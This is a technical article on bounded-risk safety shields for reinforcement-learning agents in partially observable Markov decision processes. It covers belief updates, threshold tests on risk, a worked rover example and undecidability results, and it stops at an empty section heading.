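# Bounded-risk shields for partially observable Markov decision processes

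## What a bounded-risk shield does

A shield is a program that sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks dangerous actions. The first shields for learning agents blocked every action that could lead to disaster. A bounded-risk shield allows an action as long as the probability of a later disaster stays at or below a threshold chosen by the designer. That probability is hardest to calculate when the agent cannot see the true state of its environment, because the shield then has to work from a probability distribution over the possible states.

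The agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At every time step the agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many steps it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. Early in training it picks actions more or less at random, since it has no other way to find out what they do. This is harmless in a video game, but one bad action may wreck a real vehicle. A large penalty in the reward does not prevent that, because the agent has to take the bad action before it can learn from the penalty.

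### Acting on a belief

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function T, where T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent always sees which state it is in.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP as a Markov decision process with an added set of observations and an observation function O, where O(s′,a,o) is the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′. The paper's opening example is a robot in an office building that sometimes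 mistakes a corridor for a corner and may know which corner of the building it is in but not which floor it is on.

Several states can produce the same observation, so the latest observation alone is a poor guide to action. The whole history of actions and observations is a better one, and the agent can compress it into a belief b, which gives for each hidden state s the probability b(s) that the environment is in s. This compression loses nothing that matters. As Kaelbling and colleagues note, once the belief is correct, no further detail of the past adds information about the present state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

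b′(s′) = O(s′,a,o) · Σₛ T(s,a,s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a,b)

The sum gives the probability of reaching each state s′ from the old belief. The factor O(s′,a,o) then weights each state by the probability of observing o there after action a, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A corridor of four cells in a row, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, illustrates the update. The robot recognises cell 3, the goal, but cannot tell the other three apart. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west. If a wall blocks the robot, it stays where it is. The robot starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with probability 1/3 each, and moves east. Before it looks, cell 1 has probability 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.067, since the robot may have failed to leave it or moved west into it from cell 2. Cells 2 and 4 have probability 0.3 each, and cell 3 has 0.333. The robot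 then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out cell 3. Dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells 1, 2 and 4. If the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.736.

### Minimal risk and the threshold test

A safety specification names the bad states, those that the agent must never enter: a collision, say, or an empty battery. An observation-based policy is one that picks actions from the history of actions and observations, with no access to the hidden state. The minimal risk r*(b) is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from belief b that any observation-based policy can achieve. The action risk r*(b,a) is the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the agent takes action a now and follows the safest policy afterwards. A bounded-risk shield with threshold λ applies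 one test:

allow a if r*(b,a) ≤ λ

A shield has to consider the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state, not just the risk at the next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its inlet valve lets in up to two litres a second and, once open, has to stay open for three seconds. A check that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 95 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve could close. The paper's shield keeps the valve shut above 93 litres.

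The two risks define each other. Suppose the run has not yet entered a bad state, and the belief b takes this into account. Action a may lead into a bad state at once, with a probability to be written p(b,a). Otherwise the run survives the step, an observation o arrives, and the agent faces the minimal risk of its new belief b′:

r*(b,a) = p(b,a) + Σₒ Pr(o and survival | a,b) · r*(b′)

r*(b) = minₐ r*(b,a)

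These equations can have more than one solution. If the agent has a harmless "wait" action that changes nothing and reveals nothing, the equation for waiting is r*(b) = r*(b), which any number satisfies. The minimal risk is the smallest nonnegative solution.

The definition of r*(b,a) assumes that the agent follows the safest policy from the next step on, although the agent may choose any other action that passes the test. An action risk of 0.03 therefore means that a continuation with a total risk of 0.03 exists. The total risk of a whole run of allowed actions has to be calculated separately.

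*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) already used this quantity for visible states. It computed the minimal probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state after each action, but compared it with the risk of the safest action rather than with a fixed threshold. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed threshold, again for visible states. It treats an action as safe if the probability of a violation from the current state is at most the threshold, whatever risks the agent ran earlier. When states are visible, a shield can compute these probabilities once and store them in a table. A POMDP has infinitely many beliefs, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether the minimal risk is below a given threshold, so practical shields use bounds on that risk.

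At some beliefs, even the safest action has a risk above λ, so the shield blocks every action and needs a fallback policy. The simplest fallback, which Jansen and colleagues suggest, is to take the action with the lowest risk. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead allows the action closest to the threshold and any others whose probabilities lie within a set range of it.

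### Offering actions or replacing them

A shield can apply the test before or after the agent chooses an action. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first kind preemptive and the second post-posed. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield passes on the agent's choice if the test allows it and otherwise substitutes an allowed action.

The preemptive form requires a learning algorithm that can handle a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. The post-posed form also works with a finished policy, and the agent need not know that the shield exists. However, if the shield replaces an action during training, the learner needs a reward to record for the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options: the learner can penalize the blocked action or credit it with the reward that the substitute earned. With the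 second option, the learner may well learn to keep proposing dangerous actions, since the shield always replaces them with harmless ones. Even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of them, so both options require the shield to stay in place after training. An agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then executes the first one that passes, which keeps the outcome closer to what the agent would have done alone.

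The two forms are easy to convert into each other. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, obtain a list-giving shield from a replacing one by collecting all the choices that the replacing shield would leave unchanged. To convert a list-giving shield into a replacing one, the designer adds a rule for what to execute in place of a forbidden choice. For the threshold test, both forms therefore share the hard part, which is calculating or bounding r*(b,a). In practice, they differ in how often this calculation runs. A full list needs it for every action at every step, whereas a replacing shield can stop once it has found one action to execute.

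### Shields that ignore probabilities

A shield for a POMDP can work without calculating risk, using only the belief support, which is the set of states to which a belief gives positive probability. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) developed such a shield in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, and Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined it with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. A support is winning if some policy, starting from it, avoids the bad states with certainty. The specifications in both papers can also require the agent to eventually reach a goal. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow, whatever the agent observes, is also winning.

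Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, the set of states to which it gives positive probability. If a policy has zero risk from a belief, it has zero risk from each state in the support, because any state there with positive risk would make the total risk positive. The policy therefore has zero risk from every other belief with the same support.

The designer has to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities, which are much harder to determine in many engineering problems. The guarantee is absolute as long as the model omits no possible transition. There are finitely many supports, but their number grows exponentially with the number of states that share an observation. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses this problem by building smaller sub-shields.

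The drawback is that the shield treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001. If an action would be fatal in either state, the shield blocks it until an observation rules that state out completely, however unlikely the state becomes. Carr and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a pursuit game, where their shield blocked moves that were very unlikely to cause a collision. The problem is worse for agents that perceive through a neural network. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) study agents whose network sometimes misreads a camera image. If the network can confuse many states with one another, even rarely, the support hardly ever shrinks. Scarbro and Mangal accept that the support-based shield is sound but argue that it may be too conservative to use.

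For specifications that only forbid bad states, the support-based rule is the threshold test with λ = 0. Raising λ above zero lets the shield distinguish a probability of 0.49 from one of 0.0001. But the designer then has to supply probabilities that the support-based shield doesn't need, and the guarantee depends on how accurate they are.

### The rover and the two exits

A small example makes the test concrete. A rover has to leave a chamber that has a left and a right exit. One of the exits hides a pit, each with probability 1/2. The rover has three actions:

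- "Scan" names the side of the pit, correctly with probability 0.85. It also destroys the rover with probability 0.01, wherever the pit is.
- "Left" takes the rover through the left exit and ends the run, in the pit if the pit is there and safely otherwise.
- "Right" does the same on the other side.

The bad states are "destroyed" and "in the pit". The example adapts the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can listen before opening one. Listening in that problem has the same accuracy, 0.85, but it is safe and only reduces the reward slightly.

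A support-based shield blocks all three of this rover's actions at every step. It blocks both exits because either may hold the pit. Both pit positions are possible at the start, and since no scan is conclusive, both remain possible after any number of scans. The shield also blocks scanning because each scan may destroy the rover.

The threshold test uses the belief about where the pit is. A scan result of "left" multiplies the odds that the pit is on the left by 0.85/0.15, about 5.67, and a result of "right" divides them by the same factor. Surviving a scan doesn't change these odds, because scanning is equally dangerous for both pit positions. Opposite results cancel, so the belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of results for one side minus the number for the other. The better exit is the one on the side with fewer results. The pit is behind it with probability 0.5 at a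 lead of 0, 0.15 at a lead of 1, 0.0302 at 2 and 0.0055 at 3.

Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the minimal risk at these leads. At a lead of 3 the rover should leave: the better exit has a risk of 0.0055, and another scan would cost at least 0.01. The same holds at every larger lead. At the smaller leads, suppose for the moment that scanning is the safest action. From a lead of 1, the next scan agrees with the leading side with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and the lead becomes 2; otherwise it falls back to 0. From a lead of 2 the probability of agreement is 0.8289. This gives four equations:

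r₀ = 0.01 + 0.99 r₁

r₁ = 0.01 + 0.99 (0.745 r₂ + 0.255 r₀)

r₂ = 0.01 + 0.99 (0.8289 r₃ + 0.1711 r₁)

r₃ = 0.0055

Substituting the first and third equations into the second leaves r₁ as the only unknown, which gives r₀ ≈ 0.0468, r₁ ≈ 0.0371, r₂ ≈ 0.0208 and r₃ ≈ 0.0055. The supposition holds because taking the better exit at leads of 0, 1 and 2 has risks of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.0302, each higher than the risk of scanning. The safest policy is therefore to scan until one side leads by three and then take the better exit. Of the 0.0468 risk at the start, about 0.0415 is the chance that a scan destroys the rover and about 0.0052 is the chance that the rover ends up in the pit.

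With λ = 0.05, the shield decides as follows.

| Lead | Risk of "scan" | Risk of the better exit | Risk of the other exit | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0468 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | scan |
| 1 | 0.0371 | 0.1500 | 0.8500 | scan |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0302 | 0.9698 | scan, better exit |
| 3 | 0.0140 | 0.0055 | 0.9945 | scan, better exit |

At the first two leads, the shield leaves the agent no choice. At a lead of 2, it allows the agent either to scan again or to leave now. Scanning again is safer, but an agent that earns more reward for a quick exit may leave. At a lead of 3, the shield also allows the agent to scan once more than safety requires, with an action risk of 0.0140.

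Moving the threshold changes these decisions abruptly. At λ = 0.15, the shield lets the rover leave after a single scan. At λ = 0.04, it allows no action at the start, because even the safest policy has a risk of 0.0468. If the fallback policy takes the safest action, the rover scans anyway. If it survives, it has a lead of 1, and the shield allows another scan because the risk is now 0.0371.

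## Choosing which risk the threshold limits

The rover's shield compared λ with the action risk r*(b,a), the chance of ever reaching a bad state. Other shields limit the chance of a violation in the next step or the next ten steps, or a risk calculated as if the hidden state were about to become visible. For the rover's first scan, these risks range from 0.01 to almost 0.05. A threshold of 0.03 would therefore allow the scan under some measures and block it under others, so the designer needs to decide which risk the threshold limits.

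### The next step, the next h steps, or the whole run

The cheapest quantity is the next-step risk p(b,a), the chance that action a leads straight into a bad state:

p(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(bad state next | s,a)

Computing the next-step risk takes one weighted sum over the belief. This risk is 0.01 for the first scan and 0.5 for either exit. A next-step test stops an agent from driving into a wall but misses later dangers, such as the water tank overflowing. Planning algorithms can miss later dangers too. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) describes a planner that counts the risk from unexplored situations as zero, and so chooses an action whose estimated risk is only 1/4.

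The h-step risk looks further ahead. It is the chance of a violation within h steps if the agent takes action a now and then does whatever is safest for the remaining h − 1 steps:

r*(b,a;h) = p(b,a) + Σₒ Pr(o and survival | a,b) · minₐ′ r*(b′,a′;h−1)

The recursion stops at h = 0, where the risk is zero. It takes a lot of computation because it branches to a new belief for every action and observation.

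For the first scan, the risk is 0.0199 within two steps, 0.0297 within three, 0.0367 within four and 0.0462 within ten. The three-step figure is the chance that one of three scans destroys the rover. Over so few steps, the safest course is to keep scanning and never choose an exit, so the figure excludes the risk of the pit. At λ = 0.03, a three-step test allows the scan and a four-step test blocks it.

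Published definitions count the steps differently. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) includes the action being tested in the h steps. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) starts counting at the state that follows the action. A shield with a horizon of three therefore allows the first scan under one definition and blocks it under the other.

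A horizon can also be too short to help much. Jansen and colleagues tested a ten-step shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, the shielded learner won 84% of its training games, compared with 4% without the shield. In a larger maze with three ghosts it won 7%, and in the largest, with four, it won none. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step shield cannot stop the ghosts from encircling the player before the game is finished.

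Some controllers learn a short-horizon risk from data instead of calculating it from a model. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to estimate the danger over a short horizon from the recent history and a candidate action. Their controller discards actions above a threshold and takes the least risky one if none is left. In simulated insulin dosing, a decision took about 4 milliseconds, compared with 62 for a planner that works with beliefs, and adult patients spent more time in the healthy glucose range. However, the threshold applies to a predicted risk, which may be too low.

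If the number of steps is unlimited, the threshold limits the action risk r*(b,a), which is 0.0468 for the first scan. This risk covers every danger in the model, however late, but it is the hardest to compute and may be useless in a task that never ends. Suppose every action of a machine carries a risk of at least 0.001. If the risk is exactly 0.001 at each step, the chance of a violation is 0.095 within 100 steps and 0.632 within 1,000. Over an unlimited run, the chance is 1 whichever action the machine takes first, so the test blocks every action at any threshold below 1. Jansen and colleagues chose a finite horizon partly for this reason and partly because errors in a learned model add up as the horizon grows.

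### Averaging the risks of visible states

A designer can avoid the branching over beliefs by solving an easier problem first. Let v(s,a) be the action risk for an agent that always sees the state. Standard methods for MDPs compute it once for every state and action, and at run time the shield takes the average under the current belief:

q(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) · v(s,a)

Planning researchers call this the QMDP approximation. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), the method assumes that all partial observability disappears after a single step.

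Under that assumption, the rover can see which side the pit is on. It survives the scan with probability 0.99 and then leaves safely on the other side, so the risk is 0.01 wherever the pit is, and the averaged risk of the first scan is also 0.01. The true action risk is 0.0468, because the rover may need several more scans and can still choose the wrong exit. At λ = 0.03, the averaging test therefore allows a scan that the true test blocks.

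The averaged risk can be lower than the true risk because it is calculated by choosing the best continuation separately for each hidden state and then averaging. A real agent has to choose one continuation for all the states it cannot tell apart. The averaged risk is never higher than the true risk, since an agent that sees the state can always ignore what it sees. A shield is therefore justified in blocking an action whose averaged risk is above λ, but an averaged risk below λ is not enough to justify allowing the action.

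The size of the error depends on how accurate the sensor is, because the averaged risk does not take this into account. If the rover's scanner were broken and named a side at random, the averaged risk of scanning would still be 0.01. The true risk would be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, because the rover would have to guess an exit. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. An agent can earn 1 by correctly guessing which of two states it is in, or it can wait, which gives it no information. The best it can expect is 0.5, but averaging gives waiting a value of almost 1.

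A less optimistic estimate, the fast informed bound, assumes that the agent learns the state one step late. It gives 0.0199 for the first scan, since the rover has to act once more before it sees the pit. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that this bound lies between the averaged value and the exact one. A shield that uses this bound still allows the scan at λ = 0.03.

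This optimism is most harmful before the agent takes an irreversible action. Suppose the rover is outside the chamber, where it can safely stay, and entering is harmless in itself but irreversible. The averaged risk of entering is zero, because a rover that saw the pit would get in and out unharmed. The true risk is 0.0468. With λ = 0.03, the averaging shield lets the rover enter, even though it cannot then leave without exceeding the permitted risk.

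Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, where they use averaging in a simulated car that crosses intersections with a partly blocked view. They concede that a planner of this kind never acts just to gather information, but argue that a car gathers it anyway as it moves towards its goal. Their simulations support this for driving performance. The argument is weaker for a safety test, because the car may have to commit before the view clears, when the averaged risk is too low.

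Averaging is exact when the agent has no choices left to make. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) studies a monitor that warns a landing aircraft about a vehicle near the runway. Each state has a risk, such as the chance of a crash within H steps. The monitor averages these risks, weighted by the states' probabilities, and compares the result with a threshold, assuming the worst about any behaviour the model leaves open. If the controller is fixed and part of the model, each state has one definite risk, so averaging introduces no error. Averaging can introduce error in a shield, because the shield assumes that the agent will choose the safest continuation.

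### The probability that a visible-state shield would agree

A designer may already have a shield for visible states and want to reuse it. The shield can then add up the probabilities of the hidden states in which the older shield would allow the action:

φ(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) · [1 if the visible-state shield allows a in s, otherwise 0]

The shield allows an action a if φ(b,a) is at least a threshold β, such as 0.95. Scarbro and Mangal base their shield for imprecise beliefs on this quantity. Their visible-state shield uses a set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe for a given number of steps with high probability. It allows an action if the next state is likely enough to be in that set.

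If the rover's visible-state shield has a threshold of 0.03, it allows a scan whichever of the two positions the pit is in, since the risk is 0.01 either way. The first scan therefore has φ = 1 and passes for any β. Each exit has φ = 0.5.

Like averaging, this test is optimistic about future observations, but it also discards the size of each risk. With a visible-state threshold of 0.03 and β = 0.95, an action that is certainly fatal in states holding 5% of the belief and has a risk of 0.03 in the rest passes, although its averaged risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0785. An action with a risk of 0.031 in every state has φ = 0 and fails.

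Scarbro and colleagues use a neural network to turn each camera image into a set of possible states, built to contain the true state with a chosen probability. Their shield allows an action only if the visible-state shield allows it in every state in the set. They acknowledge that even the guarantee they aim for assumes the best case, in which perception is perfect from the next step on.

| Quantity tested | First scan | Decision with a limit of 0.03 |
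|---|---|---|
| Next-step risk | 0.0100 | allow |
| Risk within 3 steps | 0.0297 | allow |
| Risk within 4 steps | 0.0367 | block |
| Risk over an unlimited run | 0.0468 | block |
| Average of visible-state risks | 0.0100 | allow |
| Probability that a visible-state shield allows it | 1 | allow, for any β |

These measures all equal 0.5 for the two exits, because an exit ends the run and leaves no later decisions to make optimistic assumptions about. The measures differ only for actions after which the agent still has decisions to make.

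### Absolute and relative thresholds

The tests so far use an absolute threshold, a limit that is the same at every belief. A relative threshold compares the action with the safest one available. Jansen and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the delta-shield, for visible states. Written for beliefs, its rule is:

allow a if δ · r*(b,a) ≤ r*(b)

The parameter δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, at δ = 0.5 an action may have up to twice the minimal risk, and at δ = 0 everything passes. This is the multiplicative form. Heck and colleagues also test an additive form, which allows a fixed amount on top of the minimum:

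allow a if r*(b,a) ≤ r*(b) + δ

Jansen and colleagues argue that in some states every action is dangerous but one is still clearly better than the rest. A relative shield always allows that action, so it never blocks every action. The rover may make its first scan under either form, since no other action is safer.

The multiplicative limit becomes stricter as the minimum risk falls. With δ = 0.5 and a lead of 2, the minimum risk is 0.0208 and the limit is twice that, 0.0416, so the rover may leave at a risk of 0.0302. With a lead of 3, the minimum drops to 0.0055 and the limit to 0.0109, so the shield blocks another scan, although its risk is only 0.0140. An additive shield with δ = 0.01 allows both actions.

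When the minimal risk is zero, the multiplicative rule becomes δ · r*(b,a) ≤ 0. For any δ above zero, only actions with no risk satisfy it. If the rover could wait safely in the chamber forever, its minimal risk would be zero at every belief, and the shield would always forbid scanning and exiting, whichever positive δ was chosen. Heck and colleagues found this problem in their experiments with visible states. Every benchmark had a policy with zero risk, so the multiplicative shield allowed no risky choice at any δ.

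The additive form avoids this, and it is the same as an absolute threshold of δ where the minimum is zero. But it was hard to tune. In many of the models Heck and colleagues tried, it behaved either like a shield that permits only the safest actions or like no shield at all. In a power-management task, a reward-seeking agent had a 0.479 chance of a violation both without a shield and with the additive one.

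A relative threshold also does not cap the risk. With the broken scanner, the rover's safest action is to guess an exit at a risk of 0.5, and every relative shield allows it. Scarbro and colleagues prefer an absolute threshold for this reason, and accept that the agent may get stuck with no permitted action. The agent often got stuck in their simulated taxiing task. When they made the network's sets of states more likely to contain the true state, the sets grew, and it became more common that no action was acceptable in every state in the set. Failures became rarer, partly because so many runs had already stopped.

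Brorholt and colleagues combine absolute and relative thresholds. Their shield applies an absolute threshold first and, if no action passes, allows every action whose risk is within a fixed distance of the safest action's. For the rover, with a threshold of 0.03 and a distance of 0.01, no action passes at leads of 0 and 1, so the relative rule applies and allows only scanning. At a lead of 2, the absolute rule applies again, allowing a scan and blocking the exit, whose risk of 0.0302 is slightly above the threshold. A designer who uses such a rule should record how often the relative part applies, because λ does not limit the risk at those steps.

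### Matching the measure to the task

The unlimited-run risk suits tasks that end on their own, such as a delivery or the rover's escape. For a machine that runs indefinitely, an h-step risk is usually the only workable choice. The horizon must then be long enough to include the consequences of what the agent commits to. For the water tank, that means at least the three seconds the valve stays open, and for insulin, as long as a dose keeps acting. None of these tests alone bounds the risk of a whole run, because the agent may take a permitted risk repeatedly.

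Whether averaging is good enough depends on the quality of the observations. With a scanner that is right 99% of the time, one scan is enough, and the true risk of the first scan is 0.0199. The averaged risk is still 0.01, but the scan now passes both tests at λ = 0.03. Averaging is therefore a reasonable simplification when the agent can soon get accurate observations at little risk, but a poor one when it must act on weak evidence.

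A safe retreat matters even more. If the agent can reach safety with certainty after any action it survives, whatever the hidden state, all the danger lies in the next step. The next-step, h-step, unlimited-run and averaged risks are then equal, and the designer can use whichever takes the least computation. A delivery robot that can stop may come close to this. The retreat has to work without the agent knowing which state it is in, so a safe exit does not count if the agent does not know which side the exit is on.

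The choice between absolute and relative thresholds depends partly on whether the system can stop or hand over to a person. If it can, an absolute threshold is better, and a stuck run can trigger a request for help. Scarbro and colleagues suggest treating a stuck run as an early warning. An aircraft in flight has to act at every step, so its shield also needs a relative rule or a fallback policy. For such a system, an absolute test is most useful before the point of no return, when the shield can still prevent take-off or keep the rover out of the chamber.

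## What can be computed and which bounds may permit an action

If the threshold λ applies to the risk over an unlimited run, the designer must determine whether r*(b,a) ≤ λ for every belief b and action a. No algorithm can do this for every POMDP, but an algorithm can estimate the risk to any desired precision, which settles almost every case given enough time. A shield that has to decide quickly uses bounds instead, and only an upper bound can justify allowing an action.

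### Why no algorithm decides every case

The proof uses a simpler device, the probabilistic automaton. It has finitely many states and reads a string of input symbols. Each symbol has its own table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. Some states are accepting, and the acceptance probability of a string is the chance that the automaton ends in an accepting state after reading it. The threshold problem is to decide whether any string has an acceptance probability above a given number.

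A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP without useful observations. Its input symbols are the actions, which the agent has to choose blindly. If no algorithm can solve a problem for these automata, none can solve it for POMDPs in general.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) gives a short proof that no algorithm solves the threshold problem. Nasu and Honda first proved this in 1969, although most of the literature credits a 1971 book by Paz. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of words, the task is to find a sequence of pairs, possibly with repeats, whose first words spell the same string as their second words. For the pairs (0, 100), (01, 00) and (110, 11), the sequence 3, 2, 3, 1 works because 110, 01, 110, 0 and 11, 00, 11, 100 both spell 110011100. No algorithm can tell for every list whether a solution exists.

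An automaton can store such a string in a probability. Take an automaton with two states, and let x be the probability that it is in the accepting one. For a word u of n binary digits, Rote chooses the transition probabilities so that reading u changes x to

x′ = 0.u + x / 2ⁿ

where 0.u is the binary fraction with the digits of u. This puts u in front of the digits that x already had. If x is 0.11 in binary, reading 01 turns it into 0.0111. The automaton has only two states, but x can hold a string of any length. Beliefs in a POMDP have the same capacity, which is why a model with a handful of hidden states can be so hard to analyse.

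Now run two such automata on the same sequence of pairs, one reading the first words and the other the second words. Call their acceptance probabilities φ and ψ. The sequence solves the puzzle exactly when φ = ψ, provided that an extra 1 after every digit keeps final zeros from going unnoticed. To test for equality, Rote builds a larger automaton that begins with a random choice. With probability 1/2 it runs both automata and accepts if both accept. With probability 1/4 it runs two independent copies of the first automaton and accepts unless both copies accept. With the remaining 1/4 it does the same with the second. Its acceptance probability is

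½φψ + ¼(1 − φ²) + ¼(1 − ψ²) = ½ − ¼(φ − ψ)²

A string's acceptance probability is 1/2 if φ = ψ and lower otherwise. An algorithm that could decide whether any nonempty string reaches 1/2 would therefore solve Post's correspondence problem. With a small addition to the automaton, the same argument applies to deciding whether any string exceeds 1/2.

Minimal risk differs from this problem because the agent may go on forever, whereas the automaton's input ends and only its final state counts. A danger that comes only at the end of the input would never affect such an agent. Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan (2009), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*, study automata that read an endless input and have a reject state they can never leave. If the reject state stands for the bad states, the probability of rejecting an input is the risk of a fixed plan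 of actions. Chadha and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether some input is rejected with probability at most x. With x = λ, this is the question whether r*(b) ≤ λ for an agent that gets no useful observations.

Studying one particular model in depth before deployment may not avoid this difficulty. A second paper by Rote, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), constructs a single automaton with seven states for which the threshold problem is undecidable even though only the starting distribution varies. Similarly, a shield's model stays fixed and only the belief changes. The result concerns finite inputs, however, so it doesn't carry over directly to minimal risk.

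Limiting the agent to finite memory doesn't remove the undecidability either. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) note in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* that the undecidability proofs use finite strings, which a finite-memory controller can store. However, they show that an algorithm can decide whether some finite-memory policy achieves a specification with probability 1, although it may take exponential time.

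### Why the smallest probability is easier to estimate than the largest

No algorithm can estimate the largest probability of reaching a target, even roughly, for all POMDPs. This is stronger than saying that no algorithm can decide whether the probability exceeds 0.05, because an algorithm that cannot decide that might still find the probability to within 0.001. Condon and Lipton sketched the proof in 1989, and Madani, Hanks and Condon published it in detail in 2003.

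The proof uses a machine with two counters that it can raise or lower by one. Such a machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether it will ever halt. The input to the probabilistic automaton is a record of the machine's run from start to halt, repeated many times. The automaton can check everything in the record except whether each counter value follows correctly from the one before, because the values can be too large to store in a finite number of states.

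Rote explains how coin flips solve this. To compare two numbers i and j, one player, "Different", flips one coin 2i times and another 2j times. The other, "Same", flips two coins i + j times each. A player scores if one of its coins shows only heads and the opponent has no such coin. If i = j, every coin gets the same number of flips, and the players are equally likely to score. If i and j differ, one coin of "Different" gets fewer flips than the others and is much more likely to show only heads. With an additional check of the remainders of i and j on division by 12, "Different" is at least 2,048 times as likely to score as "Same".

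The automaton combines these contests into a verdict on each copy of the record. It accepts if a "correct" verdict comes before ten "incorrect" ones. If the machine halts, enough copies of the true record raise the acceptance probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, the automaton rejects every input with probability at least 0.99. An algorithm that estimated the largest acceptance probability to within 0.4 would therefore decide whether the machine halts.

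For a record of m steps, Rote puts the number of copies needed at roughly 5 · 4^(m²), which is over a million for three steps and over 10¹⁵ for five. A high probability of success may therefore appear only after an extremely long input, so a search that has found nothing so far cannot rule it out.

By contrast, the minimal risk of any finite POMDP can be computed to any chosen precision. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020) prove this in the 2026 version of *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*. In *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, Giro (2010) had already proved it for automata without observations.

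Two simple calculations bound an optimal probability: the best result within h steps and the result of one fixed policy. If the agent wants to reach a target, both give only lower bounds on the maximum probability, because more steps could raise the h-step result and another policy could do better than the fixed one. If the agent wants to avoid bad states, the h-step risk is still a lower bound on the minimal risk, because violations can happen later. But the fixed policy's risk is an upper bound, because the safest policy does at least as well. The minimal risk therefore lies between the two results.

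Giro's algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the minimum probability of reaching a target. For the lower bound, it tries every input string of length r. For the upper bound, it tries infinite inputs made of a finite prefix followed by a repeating loop. Both bounds converge to the true minimum as the algorithm runs. The algorithm returns the lower bound because it is meant to guarantee that a system reaches a desirable goal with at least a given probability, whatever its inputs. For a shield, reaching the target is a disaster, so the upper bound is the cautious choice.

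### What converging bounds can settle

The algorithm of Bertrand and colleagues also covers the risk of a single action, since r*(b,a) is the minimal risk in a model whose first action is fixed. Suppose a program keeps improving a lower and an upper bound that converge to r*(b,a). If the risk is below λ, the upper bound eventually falls to λ or lower, and the shield can allow the action. If the risk is above λ, the lower bound eventually rises above λ, and the shield can block it. The only difficult case is a risk exactly equal to λ, because the upper bound may approach λ forever without reaching it.

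No general limit exists on how long the program may need in the other cases. If a designer could calculate such a limit in advance, the program could run for that long and, if it still had no answer, conclude that the risk equals λ. That would decide every case, which is impossible. The time needed to reach a given precision does have a limit, but the precision a decision requires depends on how close the risk is to λ, which isn't known beforehand.

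A designer can avoid an endless calculation by choosing a precision ε and having the program stop when the two bounds are at most ε apart. The shield then allows the action if the upper bound is at most λ and otherwise blocks it. It never allows an action with a risk above λ, and it allows every action with a risk of at most λ − ε. With λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, it can wrongly block only actions whose risk lies between 0.049 and 0.05. This error is small, but the calculation may still take far too long for a decision at run time.

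### Finite horizons and easier models

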